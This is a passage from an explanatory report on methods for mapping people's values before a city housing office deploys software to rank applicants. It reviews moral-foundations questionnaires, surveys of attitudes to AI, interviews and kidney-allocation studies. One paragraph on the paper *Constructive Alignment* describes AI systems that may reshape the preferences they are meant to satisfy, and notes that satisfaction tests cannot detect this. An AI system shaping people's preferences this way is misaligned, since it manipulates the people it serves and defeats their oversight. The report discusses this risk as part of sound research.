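| Loyalty | 0.89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.82 | 39.5% |

The reliabilities are good, and the lowest in any country was 0.73, for purity in Japan. The loadings matched almost everywhere. Purity clearly fails on intercepts, and the temple statement was its worst item. Loyalty narrowly passes: 28 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 countries) differed, and one more would have put it over the limit too. Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare countries on everything except purity, where they advise caution. Some caution seems wise for loyalty as well.

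Support for the six-part structure also depends a little on how strict the test is. A model that let every item reflect all six foundations to some degree fitted very well, with a fit index of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. The index fell to 0.896, just under the usual minimum of 0.90, when each item could reflect only its own foundation. Several items reflect more than one foundation. For instance, the item about sports teams was more closely associated with authority than with loyalty.

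Other teams have since found the six foundations in Türkiye, Italy and Ghana. In the Turkish sample of 1,099 adults, matched to the population by age and gender, the fit was excellent by the looser method. The division into individualising and binding foundations has not held up in most countries. Atari and colleagues found something like it in the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, but Peru had two clusters of a different kind, and in the other 16 countries of the main study all six foundations formed a single cluster. A housing office that reported a "binding score" for its applicants would be relying on a pattern that may exist in only a few rich countries.

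None of this shows whether the office can compare caseworkers with tenants, or people who answered in English with people who answered in Arabic. Evidence on groups within one country comes mostly from the MFQ-1. In a representative sample of 2,282 Swedish adults, most comparisons between groups were sound. In American studies, the questionnaire worked differently for Black and White respondents and for religious and non-religious ones. The office can't run the full test on groups of 30, since Atari and colleagues aimed for 200 people in each country. It could instead ask a few people from each group what they had in mind when they answered.

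### What people report about themselves

Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a score, so a person who tends to agree with whatever she reads gets six high scores. This tendency may also affect country averages. Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, and Egypt had the highest on five. Egyptians may feel more strongly than Japanese people about matters as different as incomes and chastity, or people in the two countries may use a five-point scale differently. Invariance tests are little help here, because a habit that raises every answer by half a point looks just like a stronger moral concern.

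The same tendency to agree may have affected answers in the last study. People with high equality scores also tended to favour distributing rewards by merit. The correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for proportionality, which is supposed to measure that preference. Atari and colleagues show that the MFQ-2 explains more of the variation in 30 other measures than the MFQ-1 does, on average 37% against 30%. Most of those measures were also questionnaires, so a tendency to agree could have inflated both figures.

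People also like to look good, and few will reject a statement that compassion is a virtue. Average care scores were above 4 in nearly half the countries, which leaves little room at the top of the scale to distinguish between respondents. An applicant who gets the form from the office that will decide her housing application has a further reason to appear kind, hard-working and respectful of authority. It would help if an outside body collected the answers anonymously, provided applicants believed they were anonymous.

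The purity statements are an awkward fit for a city survey. They ask about virginity before marriage and unease at an acquaintance's sexual tastes, and an applicant might reasonably wonder why the council wants her answers. Purity is also the hardest foundation to compare between groups, so the office could leave out those six statements and say so in the map. However, it might then miss a concern that matters a good deal to some applicants.

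### Rival accounts of morality

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues hold that all moral judgment has one root, perceived harm, which they define as an agent hurting a vulnerable victim as the person judging sees it. If a Brahmin family believes that a son's meal injures his dead father, the family perceives a victim, even if an outsider sees only a broken rule. The people who could not explain why they condemned a "harmless" taboo act may not have believed that it was harmless. On this view, people perceive harm in violations of loyalty and purity, so neither needs a separate mental mechanism.

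Atari and colleagues reply that such theories give no reason, beyond a preference for simple explanations, why humans should have only one kind of morality. They add that Western researchers proposed the theories for Western populations. They also found that the foundations relate to one another differently from one country to another, which they think fits a view with several moral concerns. Defenders can also object that "harm" explains very little once it covers whatever a person condemns.

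The questionnaire data can't settle whether moral judgments have one root, harm, or several. Answers about chastity would cluster together if people had a separate sense of purity, but also if they saw the same sort of harm in every breach of chastity. The single cluster in 16 countries is easier to explain if there is one root, while the weak link between equality and proportionality (an average correlation of 0.21) is easier to explain if there are several. For mapping, the harm theory at least gives interviewers a useful question. When a tenant objects to a ranking rule, they can ask who would get hurt and how.

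Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues define morality as a set of solutions to the problems people face when they live and work together. Their theory has seven parts: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. They leave out care because helping one's relatives and one's group already covers it, and purity because it solves no problem of cooperation. Atari and colleagues consider the omission of purity a serious gap, since purity matters so much outside the West. But the list fits the housing dispute rather well, because it includes obligations to family, which Irena's demand rests on, and treats fairness as a matter of dividing a resource that several people want.

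The Turkish team compared the two theories by having 1,099 participants fill in questionnaires for both and then play two games with a small chance of real payment. In one game they decided how much to give to another player, and in the other how much to pay into a common pot that the researchers doubled and shared out equally. The MFQ-2 better predicted outcomes such as religiosity and politics, explaining 12% of the variation on average, compared with 5% for the cooperation questionnaire. The cooperation questionnaire better predicted what people did with the money. Its correlations with behaviour ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, while those of the MFQ-2 stayed below 0.10. Even a correlation of 0.22 explains only about 5% of the variation in behaviour. The cooperation questionnaire also used relevance items, so the comparison was partly between question formats.

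A third group of critics prefers to determine the number of dimensions from the data. Analyses of the MFQ-1 in Britain suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, were enough, and a Brazilian study also found two factors. In open-ended interviews about morality, Iranians repeatedly mentioned *qeirat*, a sense of honour that involves protecting one's relatives and country, which no MFQ-1 item covered. Factor analysis can only find clusters among the questions that were asked.

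Such findings don't trouble defenders of the theory, who have never insisted on a fixed number of foundations and list liberty, honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency as candidates. Splitting fairness in two was a similar change. This openness makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any new cluster can become a foundation, although in principle it must still meet the five entry conditions. It also means the office shouldn't treat the six scores as a complete inventory. None of them clearly covers the auditors' demand for a reason that outsiders can check, though a score for honesty might have.

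### Vignettes and Schwartz's values

Moral foundations vignettes are less abstract than items that use words like "compassion" or "tradition", which may mean different things to different people. Each vignette describes a specific act that violates one foundation, such as mocking someone's appearance or cheating in a game, and all respondents rate how wrong that same act is. The ratings are still self-reports, and they record what people condemn in others, which may differ from what they want an institution to do.

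Shalom Schwartz's value survey has a wider scope. Respondents rate how important each listed item is as a guiding principle in their lives, and researchers combine the ratings into ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, where adjacent values such as conformity and tradition tend to be compatible, while opposite values such as benevolence and power tend to conflict.

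The two instruments overlap a good deal. Atari and colleagues found that authority on the MFQ-2 correlated at 0.76 with Schwartz's items on tradition, obedience and social order, and that care correlated at 0.50 with benevolence. The match for equality was poor. Schwartz's items on social justice and equality correlated more strongly with care (0.51) than with the MFQ-2's equality scale (0.29), as one might expect, since that scale is mostly about money.

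Schwartz's list has an advantage for a broad value map, one that includes practical goods, because it covers security and independence whether or not anyone regards them as moral. An applicant in an unsafe flat can say that safety matters to her without presenting it as a moral principle. But neither questionnaire has an item about how long a person should have to wait for a home.

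## How well moral foundations explain judgments about AI

Irena's questionnaire answers show that she cares about proportionality and about her neighbours, but the housing office needs to know whether she will object to software that ranks applicants, and what would make her accept it. Her answers help with this only if people's moral foundations influence what they think of particular AI systems.

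### The case for a connection

Telkamp and Anderson (2022) argue in *The Implications of Diverse Human Moral Foundations* that people find an organisation's AI ethical to the extent that it fits their own moral foundations. In their account, people judge the decision to use AI, the way the organisation handles data, and the decisions the system makes, so someone could approve of one and condemn another.

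If the theory applies to the housing office, people might disagree so much that no design would look ethical to everyone. A person who scores high on care might welcome software that finds families in danger sooner, while one who scores high on authority might dislike seeing a machine overrule an official. A tenant with strong local loyalty might object to the office sending her neighbours' files to an outside supplier. Someone who scores high on proportionality might accept all of this but reject any ranking that ignores years waited.

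Telkamp and Anderson suggest moral reframing for such conflicts, which means presenting a practice in terms of a foundation that the audience holds. The office could tell Irena that housing endangered families first is how a city looks after its own. This might win her over, but it wouldn't change the ranking. For a value map, reframing is more useful for finding out whether she objects to the rule or to how the office explained it.

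The argument is conceptual, with no supporting data. It also leaves out people's beliefs about the facts, without which a moral foundation doesn't lead to a verdict. Two applicants may care equally about fairness and still disagree about the software if one expects it to be less biased than a caseworker and the other expects it to copy old biases.

### Surveys that put it to the test

*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection between moral foundations and judgments about AI with 197 people, nearly all living in the United States. One group of 100 read about AI in five jobs, such as lawyer and primary school teacher, and the other 97 read about five personal health tools. One of the jobs, a "government eligibility interviewer" that determines who qualifies for public programmes, was close to the housing case. Participants said whether each system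 should be developed and whether they would use it, gave their reasons, and named a condition that would change their mind. They also filled in a 20-item version of the MFQ-1.

Loyalty was the only foundation with a significant effect on both judgments. Participants who scored higher on loyalty were more favourable to AI, with a coefficient of 0.20 each time. It is hard to say why, since the four loyalty items are about love of country, national history, betraying one's group and standing by family, which have little to do with meal-planning software. Strongly liberal participants were less favourable to AI, and American liberals tend to score lower on loyalty, so the loyalty score may partly reflect political views. Because a coefficient gives only the slope of a relationship, it also doesn't show how much of the disagreement loyalty accounts for.

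The reasons people gave varied with the system. Care was the most common foundation overall, but fairness came up more often than care in reasons about the eligibility interviewer (74%) and the AI lawyer (62%). The same 100 people judged all five systems, so their general moral profiles can't explain the difference. These percentages are rough, because a language model labelled the answers and agreed only moderately with human annotators on care and fairness.

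Care could also be a reason to support or oppose the same AI system. One participant wanted an AI lifestyle coach because "it may help improve some people's health", but would oppose it if "it caused harm to even one person". A designer could not have predicted from a high care score whether this person would support the coach.

Other general attitudes seem to predict judgments about AI better than moral foundations do. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 graduate computing students about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis and predictive policing. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, and found that all four were important drivers of attitudes in a model that also included demographics. However, the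 model assumed that values influence views on AI and not the reverse. Scepticism about technology is also much more closely related to AI than anything in the MFQ, so its ability to predict these attitudes is less surprising.

*Do left-wingers discriminate?*, a study of attitudes to the Covid-19 passport in several countries, gives an idea of the size of effect to expect for AI. Moral foundations and general human values together explained 8% of the variation in attitudes beyond what politics and country explained. A single predictor of that strength would have a correlation of about 0.28 with attitudes. If both followed a bell curve, someone in the top half on the predictor would be in the top half on the attitude about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

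### Differences between systems and differences between people

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*. Their predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability across 100 applications of AI, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. They surveyed 589 people in the United States, who each rated 12 applications for acceptability, from 1 to 7, and ticked which of five qualities applied to each one (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability). The researchers predicted each application's average acceptability from the share of people who had ticked each quality, using a model fitted to the other 99 applications.

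That is the variance between applications, but a moral profile would have to explain variance between people. A hypothetical example with three people and two systems shows the difference.

| | Sorts office email | Ranks housing applicants | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Cem | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| System's average | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

A model that predicts 6 for the email system and 3 for the ranking system explains all of the variance between the two averages but none of the disagreement among Ana, Ben and Cem. The squared distances of the six ratings from their mean of 4.5 add up to 23.5, of which 13.5 (57%) comes from the difference between the systems. Another 7 (30%) comes from some people rating both systems higher than others do. The remaining 3 (13%) comes from differences in how far apart people rate the two systems, mainly because Ben likes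 the email system about as much as anyone but strongly dislikes the ranking system.

Ben's moral profile is the same whichever system he is looking at, so by itself it could account only for the 30%. To explain the 13%, the office would need to know how a foundation interacts with a feature of the system, such as whether people who score high on authority object to machines that overrule officials. Telkamp and Anderson's theory predicts effects of this kind. Designers most want to know about these effects because they help explain why particular people object to a particular system.

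In the real data, differences between applications made up 36.7% of the variance in single ratings, so predicting 91.4% of those differences accounts for roughly a third of the total variance. The rest comes from lasting differences between people, individual people's reactions to particular applications, and chance. Eriksson and colleagues did not use a foundations questionnaire, so their result does not show how much of the rest a moral profile could explain.

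Their model is still useful to a designer, because it works with perceptions of the system itself. For 40 uses of AI by organisations, the fitted equation was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

where each quality is the share of people who ticked it. For AI that decides criminal sentences without human review, the equation gives 1.83, and the actual average was 1.85. (The match is partly built in, since this was one of the 40 applications used to fit the equation.)

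Suppose 60% of people consider the housing system risky, 50% beneficial, 20% dishonest, 30% unnatural and 60% less accountable. Its predicted acceptability is then 3.6, just below the neutral point of 4. If the office gave a checkable reason for every placement, as the auditors ask, and the share of people who consider the system less accountable fell to 20%, predicted acceptability would rise to 4.0.

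People who already dislike an application may attribute every bad quality on the list to it, so perceptions may not drive acceptance as such forecasts assume. To allow for this, the researchers averaged the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, giving both sides equal weight. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance between applications. The two sides largely agreed about which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but only weakly about which were beneficial (0.20). To understand a dispute about the ranking, an interviewer might therefore start by asking who gains from it.

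### Objections that no benefit outweighs

A safer and more useful system may not win most people over, although these results might suggest that it would. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, found that between 6% and 44% of Americans in representative samples opposed AI, depending on the application. Most opponents said that good consequences would not change their view. Most also indicated that their objection did not depend on how much AI was used and that it applied to everyone. An earlier version of the paper covered four applications and found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of them: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI.

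"Most opponents" can still be a small share of the public. A majority of opponents means more than 22% of all respondents when 44% oppose an application, but only more than 3% when 6% oppose it.

Attitudes to the different applications correlated closely enough for a single factor to describe them, so people who condemn one use of AI on moral grounds tend to condemn others. This is compatible with what Eriksson and colleagues found, because an application's qualities can explain its low average rating, while a general moral attitude to AI explains why some people rate every application low. But the researchers measured that attitude by asking about AI, and no one could infer it from a person's answers about compassion or chastity.

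Offering benefits in exchange may not answer an objection of this kind. Suppose Ben thinks that no machine should decide who gets a home, and the office offers him shorter waits and then fewer errors. If he means what he says, neither will make up for letting a machine decide, and a consensus formula that gives his view a weight of 10 out of 100 misrepresents it. The map should record his view as a limit on what the system may do. The office may still be able to respect that limit. One participant in the study by Mun and colleagues would have accepted the eligibility interviewer if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people.

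Limits like Ben's are easy to miss, because people who moralise AI usually defend their position in practical terms. If Ben says that software makes mistakes, an interviewer who takes this as his whole reason will think better software would satisfy him. The interviewer would learn more by asking whether he would accept a system that made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers do. Mun and colleagues asked everyone to complete a sentence with a condition that would reverse their judgment, and hardly anyone answered that nothing would. But that wording assumes such a condition exists, so an interviewer should first ask whether anything would change the person's mind.

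People can tell a researcher that their view is non-negotiable without having to act on it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues therefore invited earlier participants back, 75 and 573 days later, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People whose moralisation scores had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. Their attitudes had evidently lasted and affected their behaviour, but using AI less is not the same as refusing it, and some objections that people call absolute may give way in practice. *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) takes up the separate question of whether it is reasonable to hold such a view.

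### Asking about one part of a system

Researchers can also skip the general profile and ask people about a single feature. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, did this for system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a language model in advance, which take precedence over what the user types. They first analysed 1,309 prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, its communication style and safety rules. Then they surveyed 109 people, each of whom considered three topics chosen at random, so about 47 people considered each topic. For each topic, participants picked up to five of thirteen values as the most important and explained their choice.

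Participants put privacy and freedom from bias first. They overwhelmingly wanted to know what the prompts contained, but what they considered meaningful control depended on the aspect of the system's behaviour. A general measure of how much someone values autonomy would not have shown this variation.

The housing office could split its system in the same way and ask separately about reading doctors' letters, counting years waited, overriding the ranking and explaining placements. A caseworker might want full control of overrides but no control over the counting. The answers would still be values rather than claims, because someone who ticks "privacy" under doctors' letters may want the office either to delete the letters after a month or never to ask for them.

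### Choosing people or deriving requirements

The evidence gives some support to using a foundations questionnaire to choose interviewees. Suppose 400 applicants and tenants fill in the MFQ-2 and 30 volunteer for interviews. If nearly all the volunteers score above 3.5 on equality, while scores in the full group run from 1.5 to 5, the interviews will cover only part of that range, and the office should invite some low scorers. Because individual scores contain error, it should pick people near the two ends of the scale.

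Choosing interviewees by their scores assumes that people with different moral outlooks will also have different views on the ranking, and the one result for loyalty is weak evidence for that. None of these studies tested whether interviewees chosen this way raise more claims than interviewees chosen by role. A question about how acceptable the planned system is, followed by the five tick boxes, would take a minute or two and is closer to what the office wants to know. If the form has room for only one of them, the direct question is the better choice. A badly chosen interviewee takes up only an hour of the office's time.

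The evidence does not support deriving requirements from the scores, and doing so could leave applicants without a home. If applicants average 4.5 on care, the office might conclude that the system must prioritize people in danger, but care is just as good a reason to keep a caseworker who listens or to speed up decisions for everyone. Irena scored 4.50 on proportionality. She may think that people earn a home by waiting, by paying their rent on time or by looking after a parent who lives nearby, and the office would have to ask her to find out which.

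## Interviews about values

Someone has to talk to Irena to find out how she thinks people earn a home. The usual format is a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer brings a list of questions but follows up on the answers. The list keeps thirty interviews comparable, and the follow-ups let people raise things that nobody at the housing office had thought of.

### From an experience to a claim

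A good interview starts with the participant's own experience, because people find it easier to describe their last visit to the housing office than to say what they value. The interviewer then presents a concrete case, such as two families and one vacant flat, and asks who should get it. Most people want both safety and a fair queue, but they have to choose between them to answer.

The interviewer then repeatedly asks why. Market researchers call this laddering because the answers climb from a feature of a product to what the feature does for the person and then to a value. The *User guide to means end chain analysis* from CGIAR, an international agricultural research network, describes a strict version for interviews with farmers. The interviewer may ask only which option the farmer prefers and why it is important, which leaves little room to suggest an answer.

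A laddering interview, in which the interviewer keeps asking why something matters, needs a stopping point. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, sorted values by asking what each one is good for, classing those with an answer as instrumental (a means to something else) and those without one as intrinsic (good in itself). An interviewer can stop when the participant has no further answer, but should keep the earlier answers as well, because many ladders end in health or happiness if the interviewer keeps asking.

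After that, the interviewer changes one fact of the case at a time until the interviewee's judgment changes, which shows where one value outweighs another. Finally, the interviewer reads their interpretation back to the interviewee. Asking "What have I got wrong?" works better than "Is that right?", because polite people say yes to the second question even when the interpretation is wrong.

Rosa, an invented applicant, has been on the housing list for nine years.

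| The interviewer asks | Rosa answers | What the answer yields |
|---|---|---|
| What has the wait been like? | "I turned down a job in another city because I'd have lost my place." | An experience, with a cost that no form asks about |
| One family has waited nine years in a crowded flat. Another has waited one year, and damp gives their child a cough. Who gets the free flat? | "The family with nine years." | A judgment on a concrete case |
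| Why? | "Because you told us it was a queue." | A reason |
| Why does that matter to you? | "I planned my life around it. If the rules move, you can't plan anything." | A value: being able to plan |
| What if the damp had put the child in hospital? | "Then the child goes first. I'm not a monster." | A limit: serious danger outweighs the queue |
| Back to the cough. What if the office had always said that a child's health counts for more than years? | "Then fine, I'd have known." | A test of her reason: without the broken promise, her judgment flips |
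| So waiting time should come first unless someone is in serious danger. What have I got wrong? | "It needn't come first. Keep to what you told people. If you want new rules, have them for new people." | A correction and a claim |

Without the last two questions, the value map would have listed Rosa as a supporter of ranking by years waited. But her claim is about whom a new rule may apply to, and she could accept a health-first ranking for people who join the list later. The interviewer's summary was wrong, though it was a reasonable reading of her first five answers.

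### Twenty people and a kidney

Like public homes, donated kidneys are scarce, people wait years for them, and some people need one more urgently than others. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants' average age was 38, 13 were women, and as a group they leaned liberal.

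Participants imagined that they had joined a hospital committee to write new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer first asked an open question about which features of a patient should and should not count, then raised any from a list of nine that the participant had not mentioned. Next, participants thought aloud while making three choices, each between two patients. The first pair set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which people had often changed their answers. Finally, participants rated how well five descriptions of decision strategies fitted them, and talked about AI.

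Nearly everyone brought up age without prompting. Most thought that years on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some wanted to make up for years of illness and dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons can lead to different rules. If a patient had waited a long time but was still fairly well, only the first group would have a reason to move her down the list. The housing office would face the same problem if it recorded only that applicants care about waiting time.

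Participants also considered past drinking and smoking, some to judge whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for damaging the old one. Many gave priority to patients with children or other dependents, but some objected that this was unfair to people without any. Most dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant as a factor.

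Participants combined these factors in different ways. Half of them used cut-offs or otherwise adjusted a feature before weighing it. One saw no difference between one child and two children losing a parent, because the suffering was enormous either way. Others ignored small differences, or counted dependents only if they were young. When a case was hard, eight participants decided by a single feature and four gave each patient points. On the second pair, 14 of the 20 chose the same patient, but they reached that choice in several ways.

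Four people changed their minds during the interview. Two revised their view on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed their own use of hours as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Six participants expressed doubts about their judgments. Some said more information about the patients might change their decision, and one said they "wouldn't sleep well" after choosing.

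With only 20 participants, these counts say little about the wider public.

### When the same person answers differently

Many projects that try to teach AI people's moral views skip the interview. They show each person dozens of pairs and fit a formula to the choices, often this one:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ βₖ (Aₖ − Bₖ)

P(A) and P(B) are the chances that the person picks patient A or patient B, Aₖ and Bₖ are the patients' values on feature *k* (say, years waited), and βₖ is the weight the person gives that feature. The formula assumes that a one-unit increase in a feature always counts the same. If the weight on dependents is 0.5, a second child adds as much to a patient's case as the first. The participant who saw no difference between one child and two would reject this. The formula also assumes that the weights don't change.

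Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested the second assumption by repeating the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer across the six cases. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over their unusual answers to controversial cases than over their usual ones. People were least consistent when their own weights ranked the two patients nearly equally.

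Suppose an applicant gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that two of her answers differ is

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24

If the office asked 100 such applicants twice, about 24 would seem to have changed their minds even though none had. Group totals would be affected less. If 60 of the 100 usually put danger ahead of waiting time, about 57 would do so on any one day. Instability is therefore a bigger problem for a map based on a few interviews than for one based on a large survey.

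In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people completed three to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether the weights had changed. They split the participants at the median on both measures, and 153 fell in the less stable half on both. For these people, models trained on their own choices were wrong up to 16 percentage points more often than for the most stable group.

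Some participants relied on fewer and fewer features as the sessions went on. This may be because they got tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or because they worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include people's reasons.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. About 40 comparisons were enough to learn an accurate formula for each person's priorities. Participants also explained their choices in words, but language models that used these explanations predicted further choices no better than a simple weighted sum. A policy built on the learned priorities achieved 95% of the best possible score on those priorities, compared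 with 66% for current US policy. The researchers asked about the overall results of an allocation policy rather than about pairs of patients, which may have made the weighted sum a better fit.

This is a good argument against holding interviews just to predict people's choices, but a value map has another purpose. Forty comparisons might have predicted Rosa's choices well, but they would not have shown her claim about new rules for new people, because the office's promise wasn't a feature of either family.

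### Moral philosophy as a prompt

Even a patient interviewer will miss values that the participant doesn't think of. Bond and colleagues dealt with this by showing people a master list. Bednar and Spiekermann took a more open approach and asked people to consider a product through three ethical theories in turn. Utilitarianism judges an action by its consequences for everyone's well-being, virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do, and deontology starts from duties that hold whatever the consequences.

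The participants were 71 master's students in information systems, trained in both business and engineering. Twelve analysed a fictitious app for bicycle couriers who deliver food, and 24 analysed a fictitious smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform, which connects patients with doctors by video. After about six hours of teaching on the theories, the students used each theory to list the product's effects and named the value at stake.

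| Theory | What the students looked for | Ideas about values | Different values | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Consequences of widespread use for everyone affected | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47%) |
| Virtue ethics | Effects on people's character | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66%) |
| Deontology | Personal principles, fit to be universal laws, that the product would support or harm | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (57%) |

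The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values. Bednar and Spiekermann grouped these into 113 values: 41 instrumental values, 25 intrinsic values and 47 virtues. The students identified 44 of the 47 virtues using virtue ethics, including the courage that a child might lose by always having a digital companion. The values that came up often differed considerably between products. The students also covered the 11 themes that an earlier review had found in published AI ethics guidelines, except sustainability for the telemedicine platform and transparency for the teddy bear.

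The results also had gaps. About half of the ideas concerned the individual, and only about a tenth concerned society. The natural environment hardly featured, even though products such as the smart teddy bear eventually become electronic waste. Privacy and health came up for every product, and Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that students named them because they are so widely discussed.

All students used the theories in the same order, with deontology last, so it may have produced the fewest ideas partly because the students had run out of them. But an earlier pilot that gave different theories to different people found the same ranking. A more serious gap is that no group looked for values without a theory, so nobody knows how many of the 113 values students would have found if asked a plain question. The students were also guessing what matters to couriers, children and patients, so in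 a value map the students' ideas would be questions to ask those people.

The housing office can use the theories without explaining them to interviewees. Near the end of an interview, it could ask who would gain and who would lose if every city ranked applicants this way. It could also ask how ten years of using the software would change a caseworker, who might become more even-handed or stop listening. Finally, it could ask for a rule that every housing office should follow, whatever the consequences. Rosa might have responded to that last question by stating her claim immediately.

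### How an interview can mislead

Interviewers influence answers even when they stick to the facts. The kidney interviews began with some background, including that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Four participants then treated waiting time as important only within that range. This was sensible, but a different figure would probably have produced a different cut-off. The office should therefore keep the interviewer's script with the transcript. The choice of variations can also influence answers. If every "what if" concerns a sick child, danger will appear to be the overriding value in every interview.

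People sometimes tailor their answers to the interviewer. Rosa said that she wasn't a monster, and she may have put the child in hospital first because she believed that was right, or because she was talking to the people who would decide on her home. Having an outsider conduct the interview would reduce the pressure, as it would with the questionnaire. Asking what other people on the list would say also helps, since she can attribute an unpopular view to them. In the kidney study, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI might be useful and 17 urged caution, but they knew from the start that the researchers were exploring an AI aid. Keswani and colleagues add that people who sign up for online interviews may be more open to technology than most.

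A harder problem is that people may invent their reasons afterwards, as Haidt's theory predicts. The kidney researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't detect influences that people didn't mention. Varying the case offers a partial check. If a reason produced the judgment, removing it should change the judgment, as it did when the interviewer removed the broken promise from Rosa's case. If she had still chosen the family with nine years, her talk of promises would have looked like an afterthought. But people who want to appear consistent can adjust their second answer to fit their first reason, so it is better to present the altered case later, mixed in with other cases.

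Some people have no word for what matters to them. When asked how they decided, many participants in the kidney study chose a description that involved giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Some confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. What they said while working through a case was more informative. So if a caseworker says the ranking software "just isn't right", the interviewer could ask whether a lottery, or a clerk who had never met the applicants, would be just as bad. If she objects to the clerk but not to the lottery, she may mind strangers judging people. If the interviewer suggests "dignity" instead, she will probably agree, and the map will contain the interviewer's word rather than hers. Sometimes the most accurate entry is her own sentence, with a note that she could not explain it further.

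### Finding values or forming them

All this checking assumes that the participant has a value for the interviewer to find. On that view, an interview measures the value, a changed answer is an error, and the interviewer should correct it by asking again and using the answer the participant gives most often.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a language model to guide people through reflection, argues that people rarely have preferences already formed. Drawing on a 1991 paper by Fischhoff, it says that people faced with something new have latent values, which reflection turns into concrete preferences. On this account, the two participants who revised their views on dependents had no settled view until the interviewer asked for reasons, so they were not correcting a misreport.

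If interviews help to form people's views, interviewers have some power over the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that learn what people want while influencing it. If the only test is whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, the test can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has changed them. The housing office could fail in the same way, because an interviewer who patiently talked applicants into accepting the software would collect sincere and favourable answers.

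The repeated kidney cases suggest that both views are partly right. People who choose the same patient more than 99% of the time over two weeks evidently have some preferences before the session begins. In close cases, they may be forming their preferences during the session, or just wavering. An applicant probably knows before the interview that a collapsing ceiling matters more than a month's wait, but she may never have considered whether three years of waiting should outweigh a damp bedroom.

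If interviews measure values, the office needs to record little more than the person's usual answer, how many times the interviewer asked, and how often the answer differed. If interviews also help to form values, the office should also record the first answer, what the interviewer said before it changed, the person's own reason for the change, and the date. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot of preferences can misrepresent people's longer-term commitments, so an entry made before the software existed should not count as consent to the software two years later.

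The office can start before settling the philosophical question, because the fuller record is useful under either view. Rosa's entry would include her choice of the family with nine years, the question that led her to change it, and her correction of the summary. In a short call two weeks later, the interviewer would present the same two families and ask a neutral question to check whether she still stands by her claim. If her answer has changed, the interviewer should ask why before deleting anything, since she may have thought of a better reason.

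## Workshops that set limits on what a system may do

Rosa told her interviewer that the office should do what it had promised, and nobody contradicted her. In a workshop, a caseworker could point out that the rules had changed twice in nine years, and Irena could ask what the office had promised the people already living in the building. Rosa might then defend her claim, narrow it or drop it. Some workshops go further and ask the group to agree on what a system may do in a given situation.

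### What a group adds and what it suppresses

Focus groups, in which a moderator takes six to eight people through a list of topics, let researchers watch people compare their views. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* also lists drawbacks: each person gets less time, people may keep sensitive matters to themselves, and powerful members or a wish for harmony can distort the discussion.

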